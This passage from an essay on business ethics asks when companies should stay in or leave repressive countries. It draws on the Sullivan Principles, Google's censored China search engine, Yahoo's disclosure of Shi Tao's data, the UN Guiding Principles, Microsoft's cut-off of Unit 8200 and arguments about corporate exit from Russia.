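Sullivan came to share part of this view. In the mid-1980s he added a duty to work against unjust laws, and in May 1985 he gave the government two years to abolish apartheid. When the deadline passed, he asked the nearly 200 American companies still in the country to leave within nine months and called for an American embargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* quotes him as explaining that, despite the progress in the workplace, "the main pillars of apartheid still remain".

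A council of 104 chief executives rejected the call. Its co-chairman Allan Murray, the head of Mobil, said companies would carry on without Sullivan and try to persuade the government to negotiate. Ten years earlier, Mobil's president had considered even a code on canteens and pay to be interference. Mobil had moved from claiming that business could be kept apart from politics to arguing for engagement, but it decided to stay in both cases.

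In 1985 Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, had made the main argument against leaving when he said in a talk that a company that divests has "no leverage to do anything" (reported by The Harvard Crimson, 1985). But for most of its first decade the code had asked companies to use their leverage inside their own plants, and hardly at all on the government. Apartheid ended with free elections in 1994, but by then sanctions, revolt at home and the end of the Cold War had all weakened the government, so the date does not prove that Sullivan was right to urge companies to leave.

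### Google's censored search engine

Google based its case for engagement on access to information. Until 2006 it served Chinese users from abroad without censoring itself, but China's filters made the site slow and unreliable. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told Congress that the site was unreachable about 10% of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%. Google could fix the problem only by operating inside China, which required a licence that obliged it to remove results the government considered illegal.

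In January 2006 Google accepted those terms and launched google.cn. In *Google in China*, McLaughlin (2006) conceded that filtering compromised the company's mission, but argued that failing to offer search to a fifth of the world's population did so "far more severely". Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of queries. Google promised to tell users when it had removed results, and to keep its unfiltered Chinese-language site open. It also kept its email and blogging services out of China, where the police could have demanded users' data, as they had from Yahoo. Schrage admitted that Google wanted the Chinese market, and said it would reconsider if it could not achieve its aims.

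The 2% figure is a poor measure of what Google claimed to be doing. It counts a search for the weather the same as a search for a banned newspaper, though the second kind matters most if information is supposed to open up a country. *Google.cn Filtering* (nart 2006), a post on the OpenNet Initiative's website, describes how google.cn left out whole sites, including BBC News and Human Rights Watch, as if they did not exist. In *Race to the Bottom* (2006), Human Rights Watch accused some companies of predicting what officials would want removed and censoring it themselves. A fast search engine is still valuable to someone looking for a doctor or a job, and that might have been enough to justify google.cn as a useful product, though not as a force for freedom.

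Yahoo and Microsoft made similar arguments at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that February. Yahoo cited the case of Sun Zhigang, a young graduate who died in police custody in 2003. Online protests over his death led the government to abolish the law used to detain him. The case is good evidence that the internet could change Chinese policy at the time, but weaker evidence that the presence of American companies helped, because Chinese websites carried much of the protest.

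In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google recalled its promise to reconsider its approach there and said it would stop censoring search results because of the attacks and a year of tightening restrictions. Chinese officials refused to negotiate about censorship. In March Google redirected users to uncensored servers in Hong Kong but kept researchers and sales staff on the mainland (Google, 2010). When officials threatened its licence that June, it replaced the redirect with a page that only linked to the Hong Kong site (Index on Censorship, *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle*, 2010).

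Google did give up its censored search engine when conditions worsened, which suggests that the promise was sincere. But Google did not report in either statement whether google.cn had widened access to information during its four years. It had also never said how bad conditions would have to become before it left, so an outsider in 2009 could not have told whether they had reached that point.

Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that the company was building a censored search app for the country, called Dragonfly. According to its reporting, a prototype blocked phrases such as "human rights" and linked searches to users' phone numbers. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter. In October Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the app could answer well over 99% of queries, using the same measure as Schrage. In July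 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

Google's earlier reasoning supported Dragonfly less strongly than it had supported google.cn. Chinese censorship had grown stricter since 2010, and search records tied to a phone number were the kind of personal data Google had taken care to keep out of China in 2006.

### What would count as success

A company that says it does good by staying should explain how staying would produce the benefit it claims. Companies following the Sullivan Principles could plausibly integrate a canteen. But the principles included no explanation of how an integrated canteen would lead to votes for Black South Africans, and companies could follow the original version without breaking South African law.

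The company also needs to measure the benefit against what would have happened without its presence. The Sullivan signatories could have compared the share of Black managers at their South African plants with the share at similar locally owned plants. Google could have compared how often politically sensitive searches led to independent sources on google.cn and on Baidu. Someone outside the company should collect the figures, to avoid relying on self-reporting, as Colgate's high grade partly did.

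Finally, the company should say in advance what would make it leave. Sullivan's deadline was clear, public and easy to check, but he set it eight years after the code began, and many of the companies did not accept it. Without a condition set in advance, a company can justify staying whatever happens, because it can take any improvement as evidence that engagement is working and any decline as evidence that the country needs more of it.

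Advocates of engagement can reply that social change takes decades, and that a public ultimatum may harden a minister who would have given way in private. Both points are reasonable, but a company can check the earlier stages of a slow process, such as whether it has promoted anyone, and it can give its conditions to an outside body without publishing them. Waiting indefinitely also does the company little harm, because the harm falls mainly on the people living under the regime.

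### When the product is surveillance

Most of these mechanisms depend on the company bringing something to the population, but a surveillance system is supplied to the police. Installing cameras creates a few jobs, as any contract would, and the installers may work in a well-run office. Information flows from citizens to the state, whereas the case for engagement relies on information reaching citizens. A tender free of bribes gets the ministry its software at a fair price.

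More accurate software may lead to fewer wrongful arrests for crimes such as burglary, as an advocate could argue, but it harms peaceful protesters by correctly identifying them.

The supplier's influence over the customer is a more promising mechanism. Police software needs updates, training and repairs, so its maker may have more influence over the buyer than a truck manufacturer has. Polaroid's experience in South Africa is discouraging, though. Around 1970 activists attacked the company for supplying the equipment used to make the passes that Black South Africans had to carry. Polaroid responded with what it called an "experiment" in using its influence for social change, Möckel writes, and it stopped direct sales to the government. In 1977 it learned that its local distributor had secretly kept selling to the government, and it left the country.

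The government could also override a supplier's decisions. Webb describes a 1983 order requiring Standard Oil of California to sell to the police and the military. Schmidt adds that a 1980 law required companies the state designated as "key points" to cooperate with the armed forces during unrest and barred them from telling their foreign parents about the designation. A head office might therefore not find out that its subsidiary was breaking company rules.

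The company could defend selling face-matching software to the interior ministry as engagement only if the terms of sale dealt with these problems. It might load only photographs of missing children, have outside auditors read the search logs, and keep the ability to shut the system off if the police used it at a march. A supplier in Delhi with such terms would have had to shut off its software in December 2019, when the police used it at a political rally.

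An interior ministry has an obvious reason to refuse limits that the company can check and enforce, since they would give a foreign company control over a police system. Even if the ministry agreed, it could later order the company's local staff to keep the software running. If it refuses such limits, the engagement argument does not support this sale. The company could still sell ordinary software in the country, employ people there and turn down the police contract.

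## The human-rights standard for companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which most governments and many large firms endorse, do not allow a company to offset the harm it does in a country with the good, as an advocate of engagement might. A company that trains local staff or brings people online must still avoid infringing anyone's rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011, according to Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, the introduction to an online edition. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, had been working on them since 2005, while American technology companies were arguing with Congress over what Yahoo had done in China.

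### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Late on 20 April 2004, Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, was alone in his newspaper's office when he used his Yahoo account to send a website in New York his notes on a top-secret official notice. The notice restricted coverage of the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989. He signed himself "198964", after that date.

The fullest account of how Yahoo helped the authorities find him is *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (2007), a report by Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data. The State Security Bureau first emailed Yahoo's Chinese operation to ask about the account. Yahoo China insisted on a formal order, and on 22 April the bureau delivered one by hand. Yahoo China's lawyers checked that the order was valid, and its customer-care staff retrieved the data from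 servers in China. Yahoo China gave the bureau the user's registration details, login records and the contents of some emails, and supplied more data later. The login records led to a telephone line at the newspaper.

On 27 April 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreigners. The evidence against him included his written confession as well as Yahoo's records. The authorities had suspended his lawyer's licence before the trial, according to *Chinese Authorities Release Journalist and Democracy Advocate Shi Tao Early* (2013), by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body. Shi left prison in August 2013.

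Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress in February 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation, but the order named the suspected crime as illegal disclosure of state secrets overseas. Callahan learned this in October 2006 but did not correct his testimony, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee recalled him on 6 November 2007. The hearing record, *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), contains his apology and his argument that a company with local operations is subject to local law, and that he could not ask employees in Beijing to resist lawful demands and risk their own freedom.

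Tom Lantos, the committee's chairman, asked why Callahan kept calling a police state's orders "lawful". Callahan replied that they were lawful in China, though they would not meet American norms. Lantos meant that no legitimate legal system would issue them. Both were probably right, but the orders' validity in China did not settle whether Yahoo should have put itself in a position to receive them.

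Yahoo's staff faced a real danger, because Chinese law allowed up to three years in prison for obstructing state security officers. The Privacy Commissioner consulted two experts on Chinese law, who disagreed about whether refusing to hand over evidence counted as obstruction. He nevertheless accepted that Yahoo's fear was genuine.

Callahan's other argument was weaker. He said the words "state secrets" revealed little about the case because the law was so broad that it also covered military and economic information. Lantos answered that anyone working in China would recognise the charge as a common pretext for jailing dissidents. The law's breadth gave Yahoo reason to suspect the order. Yahoo's own Chinese lawyers read the law so broadly that its Hong Kong company refused to show the order to the Privacy Commissioner, in case the order was a state secret.

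Yahoo had few good choices left by the time the bureau's officers arrived. It had already decided to store Chinese users' email in China, and according to Lantos it had no procedure for its American headquarters to review police requests. A company that had thought about such requests before launching the service could have kept the data elsewhere, as Google did two years later.

Jerry Yang, Yahoo's chief executive, bowed to Shi's mother before testifying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo taken to task over China*. He apologised to her and to the wife of another prisoner, Wang Xiaoning, but still defended engagement, pointing to China's 150 million internet users and 16 million bloggers. Soon afterwards Yahoo settled a lawsuit brought by the two families. It had sold Yahoo China to the Chinese company Alibaba in 2005 for a 40% stake in the buyer. The sale put the decisions in other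 people's hands but did not protect users, because the police could still demand the same records, as Lantos pointed out.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists whether or not the host government meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond complying with national law. Callahan's defence does not meet this standard, because it addresses only what Chinese law required. However, the responsibility is not itself a legal liability, and national law still determines what a court can punish.

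What a company has to do depends on how it is involved in the harm. Principle 13 divides involvement into three cases. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| The company's involvement | Example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A factory owner locks up workers' passports | Stop | Yes |
| It contributes to harm that someone else does | A software firm helps police set up a system to pick out marchers | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
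| It has not contributed, but its product or service is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | A ministry keeps its list of dissidents in an ordinary spreadsheet program | Use its influence or try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may help |

Companies have an incentive to describe themselves as only linked to a harm, because a company that has contributed to one must stop and help to put it right. The principles include no precise test for distinguishing the two. In 2017, in comments on a paper by a group of banks, Ruggie described them as the ends of a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known, and how well it tried to prevent it. A company that avoids finding out what its customer is doing therefore moves closer to having contributed.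 Yahoo China is a fairly clear case of contribution, since its own staff looked up the account and gave the results to the bureau. Philosophers and courts have their own theories of complicity, which can set the boundary differently.

### Due diligence and leverage

Human rights due diligence, under Principle 17, is the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm to people that its business may involve. It has four parts:

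1. Assess the actual and possible harm.
2. Act on the findings.
3. Track whether the action worked.
4. Communicate what the company has done.

Companies assess risks to themselves, such as lawsuits and lost sales. Human rights due diligence also covers risks to other people, even when harm to them would cost the company nothing. It should begin as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower these risks, and it should continue as conditions change. The company should consult the people it may affect, or independent experts and human rights defenders if it cannot reach them. Due diligence does not automatically clear a company of liability if harm still occurs.

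Leverage under Principle 19 is the ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. A company that lacks it should try to get more, for instance by offering training or joining with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

The wording leaves a company much freedom. It has to "consider" leaving, but it may stay longer if the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential that the business cannot reasonably get elsewhere. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. But the principles set no deadline, and a company can go on reporting its efforts to influence a ministry for years, though it must be prepared to accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

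### When local law and human rights conflict

Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect international human rights wherever they operate. Where local law makes it impossible to respect those rights fully, companies should be able to show how they tried to honour them. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, partly because courts in other countries may hold them liable.

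The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes guidelines for multinational companies that resemble the UN principles in most respects. The OECD (2023) text is stricter about obeying domestic law, which it calls "the first obligation of enterprises". When that law conflicts with the guidelines, companies should honour the guidelines only as far as they can without breaking the law. If Chinese law required Yahoo China to surrender Shi's data, the OECD text would not support a refusal. The UN text is more ambiguous, since it requires companies both to obey the law and to seek ways of honouring human rights, but does not settle which takes priority when they cannot do both.

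Under the OECD guidelines, companies should also abstain from improper involvement in politics. The governments that adopted the guidelines evidently thought a company could stay out of politics and still investigate whether its product will harm people.

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, deals with the conflict in more practical detail. It began in 2008 after more than two years of talks, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Our Approach*, and Yang cited those talks in his testimony. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, members should:

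- ask for government demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official;
- interpret demands for personal data narrowly;
- seek clarification of demands that seem too broad, and challenge some of them in court;
- assess the effect on human rights before entering or leaving a market where free expression and privacy have little protection.

Yahoo China had already done some of this in 2004, when it insisted on a formal order and had its lawyers examine it. That did not help Shi, because the order was valid. Reading the order more narrowly might have kept some of his emails from the bureau, but not the login record that led to his office. Challenging state security in a Chinese court would have had little chance of success, and the guidelines accept that members cannot contest every demand. They also ask members to protect the safety and liberty of their own staff,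 which was Callahan's concern. The assessment before entering the market is the measure that could have protected Shi, by keeping his data out of the bureau's reach.

### Why companies might have such duties

Thomas Donaldson, an American business ethicist, gave an early philosophical defence of these duties in *The Ethics of International Business* (1989). He listed ten rights that every company must respect, including freedom from torture, a fair trial and free speech. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, he distinguished three duties that a right can create: not to deprive people of it, to help protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have already lost it. Donaldson thought that companies must, at a minimum, not deprive people of any of the ten rights and help protect some of them. He did not require companies to aid the deprived, because companies exist to produce goods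 and a fair division of labour leaves such aid mainly to others.

The UN principles set a similar standard. A company must not infringe rights itself and must use its leverage when a business partner infringes them, but it does not have to campaign against every abuse in the country.

Florian Wettstein, a Swiss business ethicist, would ask more of companies. In "Silence as Complicity" (2012), he argued that a company can share responsibility for a government's abuses by saying nothing about them, provided it is free to speak, has some connection to the abuse, and has enough influence and standing for its silence to matter. On this view, an oil company whose partner is a military government may have to object when the government executes protesters near the company's wells, even if the company had no part in the executions.

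Wettstein's argument would require companies to put pressure on governments, which is what people who distrust corporate power want to prevent. A company that speaks out may also endanger its local staff. His condition about influence makes the first problem worse, because the duty falls most heavily on the companies whose political power is most worrying. His argument is more convincing when a company's presence lends a government respectability than when the company only sells shampoo in the country.

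George Brenkert, another American business ethicist, applied the idea of complicity to google.cn. In "Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise" (2009), he used the term "obedient complicity" for following a government's orders in a way that supports its violations of human rights. He thought Google was complicit in this sense, but argued that a company may compromise on one important moral principle to protect another if it meets certain conditions.

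Brenkert's position is hard to reconcile with the UN rule that good works do not offset a failure to respect rights. If he is right, Google could have been justified in withholding some search results to give Chinese users many others. The people who lost some information were largely the same people who gained the rest. A similar defence of Yahoo is much harder to accept, because millions of users gained an email service while Shi spent more than eight years in prison. The UN rule seems right for a case like Yahoo's but perhaps too strict for one like Google's.

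Other philosophers doubt that companies have human rights duties at all. In "Should Business Have Human Rights Obligations?" (2015), Nien-hê Hsieh argued that human rights are chiefly about the duty of institutions with authority over people to treat them as equals, and that giving companies the same obligations confuses their role with a government's. Companies still have the ordinary moral duty not to injure others, and helping police to imprison a journalist for an email would breach it. Hsieh's objection matters more for demands, such as Wettstein's, that companies protect people from their own governments.

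### Voluntary rules and actual practice

A more practical objection is that nobody has to follow the standard. The OECD guidelines are voluntary and unenforceable by their own terms. People can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government must set up, but *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* describes this as a non-judicial procedure. The legal scholar Surya Deva objected in 2013 that even the wording of the UN principles is soft because they use "responsibility" instead of "duty" and "impacts" instead of "violations". Some countries have since turned parts of the standard into binding law.

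Voluntary rules can still influence companies that care about their reputation, but many large companies have done little. In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which rates big companies in several industries, gave nearly half of them no points for human rights due diligence. The scores are based on what companies publish, so some may have done work they did not disclose.

There is less evidence on technology companies in authoritarian countries. Independent assessors review each member company of the Global Network Initiative every two years, including by examining examples of how it handled government demands. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, a document from the initiative, says that the organisation keeps the individual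 assessments confidential and publishes a general report. The document also concedes that even principled conduct by companies may not improve what governments do.

The same statement cites Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that scores technology companies on their published policies. In its 2019 index, the members it evaluated earned the highest scores because of their relatively strong governance and oversight. The scores are modest evidence that members have better procedures than other companies, though companies with good procedures may also be the most likely to join. The scores do not cover how many users' data the members surrendered or what happened to those users. The thirteen member companies named in the statement were telecoms, internet and network-equipment firms. None were Chinese, and none mainly made surveillance cameras or spyware.

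Confidentiality makes sense because without it a company might refuse to show assessors its dealings with the police. But it also means users cannot tell which companies resisted an order and which obeyed. Even the assessors might not see an order like the one for Shi's data if local law made it secret.

### Due diligence on the interior ministry

Under the UN principles, the company that the interior ministry approached for face-matching software should find out, before it bids, how the police treat protesters and which other surveillance systems they have used, and for what purpose. It should talk to march organisers as well as families of missing children. If speaking to a foreign firm would endanger local organisers, the company can ask exiles or independent researchers instead. In a country that jails protesters, it will find plenty of evidence that the software could harm freedom of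 assembly, privacy and liberty.

The company then has to work out how it would be involved in any harm. A firm that sells the ministry an ordinary database might only be linked to later arrests. This company would connect its software to the city's cameras, adjust it to local conditions and train the officers who run it. If the police used the system to find marchers, the company would probably have contributed to the harm, especially since it knew of the ministry's record.

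The company's leverage is greatest before it signs, while the ministry still wants something from it. It could demand the technical limits and outside audits that a defender of engagement would also want. If the ministry refuses, the company can decline to bid, since it has no relationship to end. The exception for "crucial" relationships covers products or services that are essential to the business and have no reasonable alternative source. A customer's money hardly fits that description, even when a small company depends on the contract.

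If the ministry accepts the terms, the company still has to track what happens. It would compare the search logs with the dates of demonstrations and look for arrests that followed a match. It should also report publicly on how it deals with the risk, without exposing anyone to reprisals. A secrecy law that forbids such reporting would be a strong reason not to sell, because no outsider could check whether the limits were working.

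The company also has to prepare for a wrongful arrest and for an order to remove the limits. If it has contributed to an arrest, it owes the prisoner a remedy, such as compensation or paying for a lawyer, though it cannot free the prisoner. If the ministry orders local staff to use the system on a march, the company will be in Yahoo's position, with its employees facing the penalty for refusal.

A conscientious company would turn down most versions of this contract, but the principles do not define how much risk is too much, so a less conscientious one could complete every step, record the ministry's assurances and sell. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has since addressed this kind of product more directly, in a June 2025 report to the Human Rights Council on the procurement and deployment of AI. It called on governments to rule out systems fundamentally incompatible with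 human rights, such as remote real-time facial recognition and mass surveillance. That advice would exclude live matching across a city's cameras whatever the contract's terms, although it does not bind the ministry or the company.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to the military of an elected government, Israel's, because of how the military was using them. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

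Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

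This is a use test, because Microsoft objected to what a customer was doing, not to its form of government. The UN principles work the same way because they apply wherever a company operates. A regime test, under which a company refuses only authoritarian customers, would probably have allowed this contract, because Israel holds competitive elections. But most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in them, so the elections gave the people under surveillance little protection.

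Smith also wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. He treated Microsoft's being a business as a reason it was free to stop serving a customer, whereas Alfred Sloan had thought that being a business was a reason for a company to ignore what customers did with its products.

The case also exposed a weakness in due diligence on cloud services. Microsoft does not look at its customers' content in such an investigation, so its reviewers relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not get. The rule against looking at content protects customers' privacy, and a cloud company that read its clients' files at will would also be dangerous. But the rule leaves Microsoft dependent on journalists and whistleblowers to discover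 some of the worst misuse.

The cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance for long. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

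Human rights groups thought Microsoft had stopped too soon. In a letter made public in October 2025, Human Rights Watch (*Palestine*, 2025), Amnesty International and others asked it to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF joined another letter, which called on Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation.

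According to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), Microsoft released a final account in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the law firm Covington & Burling completed its inquiry without changing the factual findings. The company promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts, review its policies as circumstances change, and train employees to raise concerns. It had already opened an anonymous reporting channel. It also promised to re-examine how it manages foreign security clearances, which could matter if a clearance prevents an employee from telling headquarters what a customer is doing.

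These changes follow the UN process fairly closely, but Microsoft did not say whether it had contributed to the surveillance or was only linked to it. If it had contributed, then under Principle 22 it should help provide a remedy for the people whose calls the unit recorded, and the summary includes none. The defence ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI, including language translation, from Microsoft.

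## The case for refusing or leaving

Microsoft cut off the services it objected to but kept the Israeli defence ministry as a customer. Defenders of refusal go further and think that companies should not have some governments as customers at all, or should leave the countries those governments rule. Some argue that a dictator has no right to sell his country's oil or spend its money. Others argue that business with a government that systematically violates rights needs a special justification, that leaving can weaken the regime, or that staying makes a company complicit in the regime's crimes. These arguments are independent, so disproving one does not refute the others.

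### Who owns the oil

Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher who writes on global poverty, pointed out that international practice gives two powers to anyone who seizes a country. The resource privilege lets a ruler sell the country's oil or minerals and pass full legal ownership to the buyer. The borrowing privilege lets him borrow in the country's name, and later governments have to repay the loans. Both make a coup more rewarding. In *Achieving democracy* (2001), Pogge proposed that new democracies amend their constitutions to bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing for the country or selling its public property. Lenders and buyers would then risk losing their money once democracy returned. He expected rich countries to resist the idea.

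Pogge compared a coup to a robbery. Someone who buys goods from a gang that overpowered a warehouse's guards possesses the goods but does not own them. But when a gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts around the world treat the buyer as the owner.

Leif Wenar, an American philosopher, built a legal argument on this comparison. Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, reasons roughly as follows:

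1. A country's natural resources belong to its people. The two main UN human rights treaties state this in their first article.
2. Nobody can sell property without owning it or having the owner's permission.
3. A people can give permission, even by staying silent, only if they can find out about the sales, can stop them without severe cost, and are not under extreme manipulation by the seller.
4. In some countries the people can do none of this.
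5. The rulers of those countries therefore have no right to sell the oil, and a company that buys it from them is receiving stolen goods.

Commercial law protects some innocent buyers. A person who buys a Rolex at a department store may keep it even if the store tricked the manufacturer out of it, but a person who buys one from a stranger with several watches inside his coat should be suspicious. Wenar thinks oil companies in Equatorial Guinea were in the second buyer's position. Teodoro Obiang had ruled the country since 1979 and sold two-thirds of its oil to American companies such as ExxonMobil and Hess. Average income was higher than in the United States, yet most people lived on less than a dollar a day and had no safe way to object.

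Wenar used Freedom House's ratings, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), to decide which countries fail his conditions. He counted only those with a 7 for political rights or civil liberties, so that a court would find the result hard to dispute. That included Burma, Sudan and Equatorial Guinea in 2008, but not Iran, which had a 6 on both. Even so, he calculated that 12.7% of American oil imports, or more than 600 million barrels a year, were stolen. A company that adopted his cut-off could still buy from many authoritarian governments.

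*What Our Dollars Fuel*, The New Rambler's review of Wenar's later book, notes that economists disagree about how often natural resources make countries poorer or less free. This matters less than it might seem, because taking oil without the owners' permission would be theft even if the country prospered. Competition from other buyers is a bigger practical problem. The United States had barred its energy companies from Sudan since 1997, but Sudan sold its oil to China.

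Wenar's solution was a "Clean Hands Trust". If China bought $3 billion of Sudanese oil, the United States would collect $3 billion through tariffs on Chinese goods and hold it for the Sudanese people until they had a minimally decent government. Only a government could do this. In *We All Own Stolen Goods* (2008), a version for general readers published in Cato Unbound, Wenar is fairly mild about the oil companies, saying they are "merely doing what they are designed to do". He mainly wants to use lawsuits and trade policy to change the rule they follow. But if he is right about who owns the oil, executives have a reason to stop buying it before any court demands it.

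### From buying oil to selling software

Wenar's argument does not directly cover a company that sells software to an interior ministry, because the company receives money rather than oil. He limits the argument to the right to sell natural resources and leaves aside whether a regime may perform other functions of a state. One of these is keeping public order, which includes the use of police software.

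The argument could be extended to sales to the ministry, though. If the ministry pays with revenue from stolen oil, the company receives the proceeds of theft. If it pays with taxes, Wenar's conditions could apply to what a government buys as well as what it sells. Citizens who cannot find out what the police are buying, or who risk prison by objecting, would then not have authorised the purchase. Pogge's borrowing privilege is relevant if the ministry buys on credit, because an elected government might later have to pay for cameras that the old regime used against its voters.

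But the law treats money differently from watches. Someone who honestly accepts cash in exchange for goods can generally keep it, even if it was stolen, because trade would be almost impossible otherwise. A company that knows where the money came from has less of an excuse, but it can still point out that the same treasury pays for vaccines. The citizens did not authorise that spending either, and few people would want drug companies to refuse the money.

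A vaccine maker could reply that it gives the owners of the money something in return, while a company that helps the police track protesters uses their money against them. That is a good reason to treat the two sales differently, but it depends on what the products do rather than who owns the money. Wenar does not let a regime defend an unauthorised oil sale by claiming that it serves the people's interests. His argument is therefore strong against buying oil from the worst dictatorships but adds only a little to the case against selling them police software.

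### Donaldson's condition

Thomas Donaldson, whose list of ten fundamental rights anticipated the UN standard, argued roughly that, other things being equal, a company should not do business, as buyer or seller, with a government that systematically violates fundamental rights unless the business helps to discourage the violations. *The Ethics of International Business* includes a chapter on whether companies should have pulled out of South Africa under apartheid.

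Donaldson's view reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the separation claim, a lawful sale needs no defence, but Donaldson would require the company to show that its business does a particular kind of good. The American companies that followed the Sullivan Principles would have had to show that their presence discouraged apartheid itself, not only that it improved their own workplaces.

Donaldson also rejected trade-offs between different rights, according to Enderle (2015), in *'Business and Human Rights' from Donaldson to Ruggie*. A company could not offset its part in jailing journalists with the wages it paid. A company might also deprive someone of a right indirectly, by cooperating with a government. Lecture notes on Donaldson's work, *Thomas Donaldson, Rights in the Global Market*, illustrate this with Shell's relations with the Nigerian authorities who put the writer and environmental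 activist Ken Saro-Wiwa to death. Shell has denied any part in his death.

The condition is too strict for ordinary goods. Selling shampoo or insulin does not discourage violations. The phrase "other things being equal" might permit selling insulin, since people would die without it, but probably not shampoo. William Schulz, who used to run Amnesty International's American branch, took a more flexible view in 2008. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bad Business*, he thought that selling police equipment to a notoriously brutal government could amount to assisting torture. But he did not want companies to refuse to operate in every country with a poor record. He thought they should consider how severe the abuses are and how directly their business is linked to them.

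Donaldson's condition applies much better to police contracts. A company wanting to sell face-matching software to an interior ministry would have to explain how it would discourage the ministry from jailing protesters. Strict limits on the software's use might stop it from making matters worse, but they would give the ministry no reason to release anyone.

### Leaving to stop a war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to an unusually large and fast corporate exit. More than 1,000 companies left Russia or cut back their operations there. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, encouraged the exit by publishing a list that graded companies from A for leaving completely to F for carrying on as usual. He accepted that ordinary Russians might suffer and hoped they would turn against the government.

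Ó Laoghaire calls this the instrumental argument and reconstructs it in six steps:

1. Anyone who can help stop Putin has a responsibility to do so.
2. Putin can be stopped if enough Russians challenge him.
3. So anyone who can influence Russians to challenge him has a responsibility to do so.
4. The more the war hurts ordinary Russians financially, the more likely they are to challenge him.
5. Companies can hurt them financially by leaving.
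6. So companies have a responsibility to leave.

The fourth step is the weakest. Ó Laoghaire tests it against research on economic sanctions, which also work by causing economic pain and which usually fail to achieve their aims, especially against large autocracies. This is partly because rulers control scarce goods and can keep them for themselves and their allies while everyone else goes without. A government that fears unrest may become more repressive, and citizens may rally round it if they blame foreigners for their hardship. The argument also requires that the benefits of leaving outweigh this harm, which is hard to defend if the chance of ending the war is small.

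When companies leave on their own initiative, the host government can seize the assets they leave behind. Their departure can also weaken their home government's bargaining position, because that government cannot credibly promise that investment will return after a peace deal if the companies refuse to go back. The pressure is also rarely complete. Holliday (2005) observed in *Doing Business* that campaigners on Myanmar usually targeted companies well known in the West. Others continued to trade and invest, so the country was never isolated.

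At the end of his article, Ó Laoghaire suggests a better version of the argument. If companies routinely left countries that started unjust wars, governments might be less willing to start them. Leaving Russia could then be worthwhile even if it did nothing to end the war in Ukraine. This is plausible, but governments would have to believe that companies would leave next time, and it would be hard to tell how many wars this had prevented.

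The case for refusing to supply the police does not depend on the fourth and fifth steps. A company can refuse to sell face-matching software without making anyone poorer, and the police will be able to identify fewer protesters, at least if they cannot get similar software elsewhere. The evidence that economic hardship seldom sways dictators is therefore no argument for selling to the interior ministry.

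### Keeping clean hands

Other people wanted companies to leave Russia whether or not it would shorten the war. Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's prime minister, criticised the food company Nestlé for staying, on the grounds that its taxes paid for killing "defenseless children & mothers". Ó Laoghaire calls this the clean hands argument:

1. Being complicit in an unjust war is immoral.
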